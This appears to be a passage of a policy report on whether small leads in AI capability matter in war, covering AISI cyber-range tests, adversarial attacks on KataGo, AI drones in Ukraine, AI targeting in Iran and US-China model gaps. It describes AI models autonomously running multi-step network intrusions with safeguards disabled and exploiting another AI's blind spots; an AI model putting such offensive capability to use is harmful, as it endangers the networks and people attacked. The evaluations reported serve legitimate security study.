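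The differences in temperament are probably real. Payne and Alloui-Cros had already found similar patterns in nearly 32,000 decisions by earlier models in repeated games of cooperation and betrayal. OpenAI's models tended to keep cooperating, and did much worse against hostile opponents as a result. If a government used a language model for crisis advice, the model's level of caution might therefore affect the government more than a slight advantage in reasoning would.

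### Thresholds in cyber attacks

Breaking into a computer network usually takes many steps, and an attacker who fails at one may get nothing. A small improvement in capability can therefore make a large difference to the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured this on simulated company networks called cyber ranges.

One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on about 20 machines to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a chain that includes exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

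Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16 steps of the attack. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

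An improvement of about two percentage points at each step may be enough to produce such a jump. If all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, a model that succeeds at each one 96.3% of the time completes the whole attack and gets the data 30% of the time. At 98.4% per step, it does so 60% of the time. The real steps vary in difficulty, and models often get stuck at particular ones, so the actual threshold may be sharper or more gradual than this.

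Ten attempts is also a small sample. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview had been equally likely to finish, a difference as large as 0 versus 3 completions would occur about one time in five. Mythos Preview's higher average number of steps and its results on other cyber tasks are additional evidence that it was better.

An AI system that is only two months ahead may have more than a small edge. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model with a two-month lead could complete tasks that are 34% longer, and one with a six-month lead could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long. A lead in months therefore can't be treated as equivalent to a 10% edge, although task length doesn't translate directly into military strength.

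The sharpest threshold so far appeared in December 2026. AISI had spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released that year would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy had stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers hadn't planted a route for the attacker to find.

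AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference between these two models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

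The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly completed the easier range, The Last Ones. Two models look similar on a test that both almost pass or both always fail. Zero Energy happened to be hard enough to separate them completely. Whether a small gap in AI matters therefore depends partly on how good the target's defences are, much as it did for fleets that could stop most of a missile salvo.

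Both Astra models always succeeded, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If a security team had found and removed every intruder after 24 hours, the newer model would have succeeded in at least half of its runs and the older one in no more than half.

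But Zero Energy had no security team. The range ran automated protection software, though AISI had turned off some Windows defences for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against carrying out cyber attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the results as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The Centre also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

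An attacker with a slightly worse model can sometimes compensate by using it more. On The Last Ones, models kept making progress as AISI let them process more text, up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). An attacker can also make more attempts. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, three independent attempts have a 66% chance of at least one success, slightly better than a single attempt by a model that succeeds 60% of the time. Retrying works only if a failed attempt doesn't alert the defender.

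The rival may also catch up soon. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best freely downloadable models four to seven months behind the frontier, so an attacker whose model crosses a capability threshold first might have to use that advantage quickly. Defenders with early access to the better model could use the same months to find and fix their own weaknesses.

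### When the weaker Go program wins

Elo ratings place every player on a single scale. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C, then A should score 76% against C. Experiments with the board game Go show that such predictions can be badly wrong.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could beat it. No set of Elo ratings can describe all three players, because the attacker's win rate implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, while KataGo would easily beat those amateurs.

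Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save its stones. Giving KataGo much more time to search for moves made the attack less successful but didn't reliably stop it.

People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, used it to beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. The trained attacker won only a small share of its games against other leading Go programs, but Pelrine could adapt the method to beat them too.

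The researchers could play against a copy of KataGo as often as they wanted and use its internal evaluations while training the attacker. A military rival might lack this large advantage. It would need to steal the software, capture a drone that ran it, or build a good imitation. If both sides relied on the same freely available model, though, each would already have a copy to practise against.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three ways to repair this weakness. One trained KataGo on positions that illustrated the attack, another repeatedly trained it against new attackers, and the third replaced its usual neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat every defended program in most games, usually with variations of the same attack.

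Average performance is an unreliable predictor of who will win a war. A drone program might win 64% of test engagements against a wide range of opponents and still lose nearly every engagement with an enemy that has found a flaw in it.

A side with slightly better general AI might still have an advantage, because its models might find the rival's weaknesses sooner. On Zero Energy, the Astra models discovered routes that the designers hadn't planned, and solved unfamiliar problems by testing their own hypotheses. But the Go experiments suggest that the stronger side's systems would still have weaknesses, and that a less capable opponent could find them with enough practice. Using several different programs would limit the damage from any one flaw, but it would mean putting some worse software into service.

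### Outside the rules

Organisers of games and tests decide in advance what counts as winning, and they usually give every victory the same value. In war, an air force could win most of its dogfights but lose the few that protect its fuel supply. Commanders can also accept losses in one place to gain something elsewhere, but those losses would be counted in a rating only as defeats.

Test ranges are reset after each attempt. A real target that discovers a break-in may fix the vulnerability, warn its allies or disconnect the network, so an attack that worked 12 times in a row in testing might work only once. An attacker also needs to get into a particular network at a particular time. Disabling an air defence system is far more valuable an hour before an air raid than a week after it, but a range that scores only whether the model gets in would give both attacks the same score.

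The side with worse software can also avoid the contest. It can jam the link the opposing AI system depends on, hide from its sensors, or fire missiles at the airfield before the better aircraft take off.

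## Recent wars in which AI was used

In Ukraine, engineers began putting AI into small drones in large part because of jamming, and both sides now use AI. Commentators have credited AI with a part in the air fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and the United States used it to choose targets in Iran in 2026. The sides were much more evenly matched in some of these wars than in others.

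### Guided drones in Ukraine

Russia has several times as many people as Ukraine and a much larger economy, but neither country has been able to defeat the other in almost five years of full-scale war.

Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link and crashes into a target. Jamming cuts the link. The Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month, and that Russian electronic warfare was a major cause. By late 2024, Ukraine was using dozens of AI systems to get drones to their targets without a pilot, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*.

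With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone to the area and picks the target. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the last part of the flight. Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of about 200–300 metres, so a drone that locks on from further away no longer needs its link to the pilot when jamming cuts it.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the analyst Kateryna Bondar, gives the most detailed estimate of how much autonomous navigation improves drone strikes. In that estimate, hit rates rise from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

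These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone companies, not from a trial. Several interviewees agreed on them, but the companies have products to sell. The gain also depends heavily on the pilot. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time, so guidance would roughly double their hit rate, not multiply it by five. A drone that hits a tank may also miss its weak point and only disable the tank rather than destroy it.

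CSIS lists four causes of failure: jamming, pilot error, hills and buildings that block the signal, and moving targets, which are hard to hit when the link has a delay of two or three seconds. Guidance can help with all four once the target is in view, but does little for a drone that never gets close enough to see it. The 70–80% figure may count only drones that came close enough to lock on. If so, and if 40% of drones failed on the way, the overall hit rate would be about 45%.

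The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) was much less optimistic and found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested guidance for almost two years called it "raw". Pilots struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target, and the software had trouble following moving vehicles. The manufacturer also said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres, whereas CSIS gives an average of one kilometre in combat. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then swerves and hits a pile of debris.

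Each account could be accurate for a different product. The same manufacturer said that guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly further. But a range this wide means nobody outside the two armies knows the real hit rate to within 10%.

### From one drone to a whole force

AI guidance can make a drone much more effective but help an army only slightly if few of its drones have it. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones. If guidance makes a drone four times as likely to hit, putting it on 0.5% of drones raises total hits by only 1.5%.

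Bondar estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. If guidance makes half of a fixed number of drones four times as likely to hit, total hits rise by a factor of 2.5. The claim in Breaking Defense (2025) that this is "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" therefore looks far too high.

All these figures compare having guidance with not having it. A small edge would be more like one side's guidance hitting 75% of the time and the other's 82%, and no public figures from Ukraine seem to compare two such systems. A technology can also transform the fighting without changing who wins, partly because both sides may adopt it. If both sides' drones become four times as deadly, Lanchester's equations give the same winner with the same number of survivors, but the fighting ends sooner.

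### How long an advantage lasts

Both armies also used fibre-optic drones, which avoid jamming without AI. Each drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies, so there is no radio link to jam. The Institute for the Study of War points out that wire-guided weapons are decades old. Russia began using these drones to serious effect in mid-2024, and a year later Ukraine was still trying to match Russian production.

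Ukraine had more success with cheap interceptor drones, which hunt the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against its cities. Ukraine's defence minister said that the interception rate doubled in the first four months of 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukrainian civilians face new threat from Russia's upgraded jet drones*. Russia responded by sending more jet-powered drones, which are harder to catch. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) explains that jet-powered drones threaten the cheap layer that makes air defence affordable, although they don't beat Ukraine's missile defences.

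The table adds two cases in which AI was more important, the Lancet-3 and an American drone called the Hornet:

| New capability | When it appeared or took effect | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based target lock on Russia's Lancet-3 | Mid to late 2023 | Ukraine demonstrated similar drones in March 2024 | 3–9 months |
| Russian fibre-optic drones | Mid-2024 | Ukraine was still catching up in June 2025 | About a year or more |
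| Ukrainian interceptor drones | January–April 2026 | Russia was moving to jet-powered drones by June 2026 | A few months |
| Ukraine's Hornet drones | Spring 2026 | Russian forces had partial countermeasures by autumn | About six months |

These cases attracted attention, so they may not be typical, and they mix copying a weapon, countering it and matching its production. But even the longest advantage, that of a cable-guided drone, did not last much more than a year.

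CSIS expects encrypted software to keep its advantage longer than hardware, which either side can copy within weeks. But encryption only protects against copying. Russia countered Ukraine's interceptor software without needing to copy it, by using a faster engine.

The Hornet drone is probably the AI system most likely to have affected a whole campaign. Ukraine began using it in spring 2026 in a campaign against Russian supply trucks. It is made by a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and can fly more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Teslova reports in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026) that its developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a general area, where the software finds and follows targets.

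Forsal.pl's *Drony demolują logistykę, ale nie zatrzymują rosyjskiej armii* cites Ukrainian defence ministry data showing that successful drone strikes more than 20 kilometres away rose almost 13-fold from the start of 2026, and those beyond 50 kilometres rose 44-fold. But Ukraine was also giving medium-range drones to ordinary brigades for the first time and planned to buy over 100,000 of them that year. Because the drones' numbers, range and software all changed together, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the AI.

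Even the Hornet's resistance to jamming is only partly due to AI. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym*, its control link uses the same frequencies as Russian tactical radios, so Russian units that tried to jam it would also cut off their own communications.

Later in the year, a Ukrainian officer wrote that Russian forces had partly learned to counter the Hornet, and that trends in this war change every few months (UNIAN, *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet, що влаштували "логістичний локдаун"*). This is one man's account, and *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) still described medium-range drones as effective in some of the heaviest fighting. The advantage had probably shrunk but not disappeared.

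Timing makes such an advantage hard to use. Officers quoted by Forsal.pl expected attacks on supplies to take three or four months to affect the front. If an army waits to see that effect before starting its offensive, the weapon may already be becoming less effective.

### Why neither side has won

Russia's advance slowed sharply in 2026. A NATO official quoted in UNIAN's *Russia is losing 50,000 troops every month* said that Russia had taken about 120 square kilometres that year, compared with 4,000–5,000 in 2025. An AFP analysis found that Russia had gained an average of about 10.5 square kilometres a month since May, according to 24hod.sk's *Ruská armáda získala v novembri na Ukrajine len necelých 20 štvorcových kilometrov* (2026). Russia tried again to break through in the Donbas in the autumn but had failed by early December, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked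 in a fierce new battle* (2026).

Russia was already losing more ground than it gained in April and May, before the Hornet campaign could have had much of its delayed effect, so the timing doesn't fit well with AI as the cause. CSIS analysts cited by UNIAN attribute the slow advance to minefields, layered fortifications and large numbers of drones along a 20-kilometre strip. Russia also lost about 455,000 personnel in 2026 and recruited only about 415,000, according to the NATO official.

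Drones and ground robots don't necessarily use AI. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* notes that in a comparable operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control.

Two US Air Force majors argue in The Hill's *No, AI will not win the next war* that Ukraine is a warning against relying on AI, since both sides use it and the war is still one of attrition. AI hasn't produced a quick victory, but it could still be having a large effect, because each side's gains can cancel out the other's. Ukraine is the weaker country on paper, and without its drones it might have lost much more territory. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War rejects the word "stalemate" because Ukrainian drones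 are pushing Russian supplies further from the front.

### India and Pakistan

The air battle of 7 May 2025 was in some ways a better test of near-equal forces. India launched air strikes on Pakistan after blaming it for an attack in Kashmir. About 110 aircraft then fought for an hour at night, according to expert estimates in a Reuters report republished by RNZ (2025). India has the larger air force, but both sides flew modern fighters with long-range missiles.

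Pakistan's Chinese-made J-10C fighters shot down at least one of India's French-made Rafales, according to US officials. India later acknowledged losing an unspecified number of aircraft. ProPakistani's *Inside Story of How Pakistan Shot Down India's 'Invincible' Rafale* (2025) reports that Pakistan claims to have shot down six Indian aircraft, including three Rafales. The head of the French air force saw evidence of three Indian losses, according to Samaa TV. India's air force chief later claimed that India had shot down six Pakistani aircraft, which Pakistan denies.

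Michael Dahm, a specialist on the Chinese military, thinks Pakistan's network may have been more important than its fighters. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Biggest News from India-Pakistan Air Battle*, he describes how Pakistan can connect ground radars, fighters and early-warning aircraft, so that one can launch a missile and another can guide it. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), such coordination is harder for India because its aircraft and missiles come from several countries.

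India had also misjudged the enemy's weapons. Its pilots believed that the export version of China's PL-15 missile could reach about 150 kilometres, but a J-10C fired one from roughly 200, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in The Aviationist (2025). If those figures are right, each missile could threaten an area about 78% larger than the pilots had assumed. This difference is far bigger than a 10% edge, but it depended on surprise, and India now knows the range.

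Political orders may also have contributed to India's losses. An Indian defence attaché said that India lost aircraft because its political leaders had told the air force not to attack Pakistani military bases or air defences. The Indian embassy said that reports had taken his remarks out of context.

A link that passes a radar track from one aircraft to another needn't involve AI. The Asia-Europe Institute describes the PL-15s as "AI-guided", but no public evidence seems to show that AI affected the result. India's deputy army chief accused China of supplying Pakistan with live information during the fighting. He gave no evidence, and Pakistan denies it, according to Dawn. If he was right, Pakistan's air force had help from the intelligence system of a much stronger power.

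Many of these accounts repeat the same Reuters investigation, so they don't confirm one another. Even with perfect records, one night with a handful of losses would provide far too little data to estimate *m*. The battle also didn't settle the conflict. Three days later, India struck Pakistani air bases and a ceasefire took effect.

### Operation Epic Fury

The clearest case of a military using a leading AI model at scale is the American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

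American forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day, according to Defense One (2026). Later totals come from Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*, CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) and Kane and Chaudhry. The daily averages are original calculations:

| End of period | Total so far | Average per day since the previous row |
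|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 1,000 targets | Over 1,000 |
| Day 10 | Over 5,000 targets | About 440 |
| Day 29 | Over 11,000 targets | About 320 |
| Day 38 | 13,000 strikes | About 220 |

The last row counts strikes, not targets, so it isn't strictly comparable. But the tempo clearly fell after the first day. This could be because the best fixed targets were gone, or because aircraft and weapons were limited.

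Kane and Chaudhry also cite a claim that Maven has since reached 5,000 targets in a day. If that is true, the software can produce targets more than ten times as fast as American forces were striking them by the second and third weeks. A slightly better model would then have added little, because the campaign wasn't limited by the number of targets the software could suggest. It might still have helped by choosing better targets, but counts of strikes can't show how many targets were correct or important.

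The comparison with 2003 doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. Between the two wars, the United States acquired better sensors and many more precision weapons. Planners can also prepare a list of first-day targets long before a war starts, so we can't infer from the 1,000 targets how many Claude helped to find.

An even bigger problem is that the war was so unequal. After the first American strikes and hundreds of Iranian missile and drone attacks, CENTCOM reported no American casualties and minimal damage to its bases. By 28 March its forces had damaged or destroyed more than 150 Iranian vessels. The contest function implies that a 10% improvement can hardly raise the chances of a side that is already this far ahead. AI may have made the campaign faster or cheaper without changing which side would win.

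Maven also worked under favourable conditions. In a war between near-equal powers, the enemy would attack the satellites, communications and data centres that such a system needs, and fewer aircraft would survive to strike the targets it found. AI could be worth less for those reasons, or it could be worth more because missing a mobile missile launcher would do much more harm against an enemy that might win.

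### A war that hasn't happened yet

The evidence for AI's effect is strongest for single engagements, where AI guidance seems to help some drones hit their targets. The evidence is much weaker for campaigns and wars, because AI arrived together with more drones, longer-range missiles or overwhelming air power, and its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

Ukraine could measure at least the first step, the effect of guidance on hit rates, by fitting guidance to a random half of otherwise identical drones. If the true hit rates were 15% without guidance and 75% with it, about ten flights of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a 10% improvement in the guidance, from 75% to 82.5%, would take about 470 flights with each version, which is a small number for a country that built over 5,000 drones a day in 2024. Either army may already have run such a test in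 secret. The results would apply only to current Russian defences and might be out of date within months.

All this evidence may well be too early to show how much small differences in AI capability matter. No war has yet been fought between two forces that both use advanced AI throughout their intelligence, planning and weapons, with one side's AI slightly better than the other's. Ukraine's systems do narrow jobs, and in September 2026 experts quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* still thought that drones would need human operators for some time. The military capabilities of AI are "just beginning to be known", according to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction*, and it's unclear which country is furthest ahead.

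Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, thinks it is probably too early to judge drones, because a well-equipped force that combined all its arms might break through before they had much effect. His argument suggests that people studying the war in Ukraine could overestimate the importance of drones as easily as they could underestimate it.

This objection is a good reason not to treat Ukraine's slow-moving front as proof that a small lead in AI would never matter, but it is not evidence that such a lead would be decisive. In Ukraine, an effective response to a new weapon has usually taken a few months to a year, about as long as the gap between the best American and Chinese models. More capable AI might help the side that is behind find countermeasures within weeks. It might also let the side that is ahead introduce its next advantage before the enemy has dealt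 with the last one.

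## How a lead in AI models becomes a lead in fielded forces

Researchers estimate America's lead over China in AI by giving many models the same tests and working out how long ago the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has now. Most of the recent estimates are between four and eight months. Armed forces often take years to adopt a new capability, so a lead that short may disappear or even reverse before troops can use that capability.

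### How researchers estimate the lead

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 2023 to about December 2025, it calculated how long it had been since the leading American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. This gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

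Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, while American companies keep their best models closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind for January to May 2026. This method favored open models because it counted an open model as caught up unless the older closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the gap grew to six months.

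The open models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the same data can also give a gap of about seven months.

Tests by CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and kept some questions private. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% to 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, but 90% to 96% on a well-known public set of science questions.

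Developers can prepare for a public test. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many AI companies buy training data for the tests where they are behind. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its four-month figure may be too low. CAISI's method seems better for estimating what a model can do on an unfamiliar problem, which is closer to what an army needs. A later CAISI assessment (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, was about as capable as an American one from December 2025.

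The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the length of the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short cyber exercises, but on long simulated attacks it matched only a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index.

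It's hard to tell from these figures whether the gap is growing. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence said it had shrunk to a record low of 3%, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the gap might widen to nine months, but didn't explain where that figure came from.

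Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of scale. The 3% figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. On the Artificial Analysis index, which Tom's Hardware used, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65, a gap of 28%. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. These comparisons cover different models and months, but they are another reason not to use a percentage gap between test scores in a contest function.

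All these estimates also leave out secret models. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models it doesn't release, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks. American companies hold back some of their best models too.

### From months to ratios

The earlier conversion from months to a ratio, for cyber tasks, works for any measure that doubles at a steady rate. One common measure comes from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. If that length doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months is a ratio of 2^(*L*/*d*):

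| Model lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

None of these leads is small by this measure. A 10% edge in task length would be a lead of just 17 days if the length doubled every four months, or 29 days if it doubled every seven months.

The middle column uses an estimate for closed models by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones and found that their task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and trends fitted to a few models are too noisy to support that forecast.

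A ratio in task length is not the same as a ratio in fighting effectiveness. If it were, the side with a six-month lead would win more than 99% of engagements, given a ratio of 2.8 and *m* = 5.

One reason it isn't is that many military tasks are short. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task is *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The follower's model has an *h* of 10 hours and the leader's has 28. This curve is a simplification, and real models fail at some very short tasks, but it shows how the value of a lead depends on the job:

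| Task | Time for a person | Follower succeeds | Leader succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an image for vehicles | 1 minute | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Summarising a batch of messages | 1 hour | 91% | 97% |
| Breaking into a small company's network | 20 hours | 33% | 58% |

The leader gains almost nothing on the first task and a great deal on the last, although the ratio between the models is 2.8 throughout. The lead could still matter for short tasks if mistakes are very harmful. In this example, the leader's model misjudges images just over a third as often as the other model, which might prevent some attacks on the wrong vehicle.

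Better performance at these tasks then has to make the whole force stronger. An earlier example assumed that a 1% improvement in models raises a force's strength by 0.3%. If the same relationship applied to task length, a ratio of 2.8 would make the force 36% stronger. With 0.03% instead, the force would be only 3% stronger. No public study seems to have measured this number for any army, so even with a perfect estimate of the model lead, we would know little about the gap between fielded forces.

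### How the follower can field a capability first

As in the earlier example of countries A and B, the side with worse models can still field a capability first. If the leader takes 36 months to turn a model into a fielded capability, and its rival's models are five months behind but it takes 30 months, the rival's troops have the capability a month sooner. The leader fields it first only if its lead in models is longer than the extra time it takes to field the capability.

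The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of months is meaningless because adoption takes years. This argument is incomplete, because a long delay doesn't remove a lead by itself. If both sides took exactly 36 months to adopt a new model, the side with a five-month lead would still field the capability five months earlier. The lead becomes unreliable because military projects are early or late by much more than five months.

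If each side expects to take 36 months to turn its models into a fielded capability, and each delay varies independently with a standard deviation of 12 months, the side with the better models fields the capability first only about 62% of the time. These delays are illustrative, but an error of a year is not unusual for a three-year military project.

### What slows the United States down

Aaron Estes, the former defence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. Closing that gap requires clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who is responsible, and connections to older systems that were not designed for AI.

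The AI Acceleration Strategy that Hegseth signed in January 2026 was meant to shorten this delay by merging overlapping innovation offices, but The Cipher Brief reports that the budget didn't reflect the change. In March, the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works when the enemy has cut off communications. It was still at an early stage months later.

The Maven project suggests that building the connections in a targeting system takes much longer than adding a new model to it. The Pentagon began Maven in April 2017, almost nine years before the war with Iran. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and by the end of February 2026 US Central Command was using Claude through Maven to choose targets. Claude was already on classified networks before the contract, so those seven months are only a rough measure of the delay, which was certainly far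 less than nine years.

An armed force that already has an AI system can replace the model inside it, and how often it does so matters as much as the lead in models. Suppose country A's newest models are five months ahead of country B's. A updates its forces once a year, so the model its troops use is six months old on average. B updates every two months, so its troops' model is one month old on average, which puts it six months behind A's newest model. The two forces therefore use equally advanced models on average, even though A's laboratories are still five months ahead.

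Politics can also interrupt adoption. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American company, and Anthropic sued. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies called this treatment of American AI companies "a strategic gift to Beijing."

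A military that loses one supplier may not have to settle for a much worse model. In Epoch's data for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which is less than two months of progress. The bigger problem is probably the time needed to connect a different model, repeat the testing and retrain users. A dispute with a supplier would therefore do less harm to a military that can switch models easily than to one with a slightly better model that it can't replace.

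### What slows China down

China may find it easier to get companies to cooperate. In their March 2026 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies described a centralised system that lets China bring civilian AI companies directly into military modernisation. The Cipher Brief concludes that China can put its technology industry to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a law first.

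Chinese military writers are less confident. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers with links to China's armed forces. The articles describe modernisation in three stages. The first is modern weapons, the second is digital networks that collect data from those weapons, and the third is AI that manages the data and automates some of the weapons. The long-term goal is to match or surpass the US military by mid-century.

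Most of the research concerns the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Chinese researchers want AI to combine information from different services, coordinate groups of machines and move data faster. They also want it to manage stocks and speed up deliveries to the front. These uses depend on more than model quality, and a force whose ships and aircraft can't exchange data would gain little from a better model.

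The writers worry about scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who don't understand AI. China's lack of recent combat probably worsens the data shortage. They also fear hidden backdoors and "information cocoons", in which a system keeps showing a commander information that supports what he already believes. Wang and colleagues found much less discussion of escalation or loss of control over AI, both of which Western writers often raise.

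These journals are better evidence of what the Chinese military wants than of what it has. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that academic writing may not match practice, so they also collected some reported uses of AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian criticises American commentators for treating Chinese ambitions as achievements and generalising from single examples. One known use of DeepSeek's models is in military healthcare, which is useful but very different from automating a kill chain.

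Neither country publishes how many months it takes to field an AI capability. China might have fewer legal obstacles and the United States has much more recent combat experience, so we can't say with confidence which is faster. A difference of only six months either way would cancel or double the model lead, by most estimates of its size.

### How the follower catches up

*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that distillation is a major reason the American lead has shrunk. In distillation, developers send many questions to a stronger model and train a weaker one to reproduce its answers. They need only the answers, so this works even on closed models. It also reduces the computing power they need. That weakens American controls on chip exports, which are meant to slow China by limiting its computing power.

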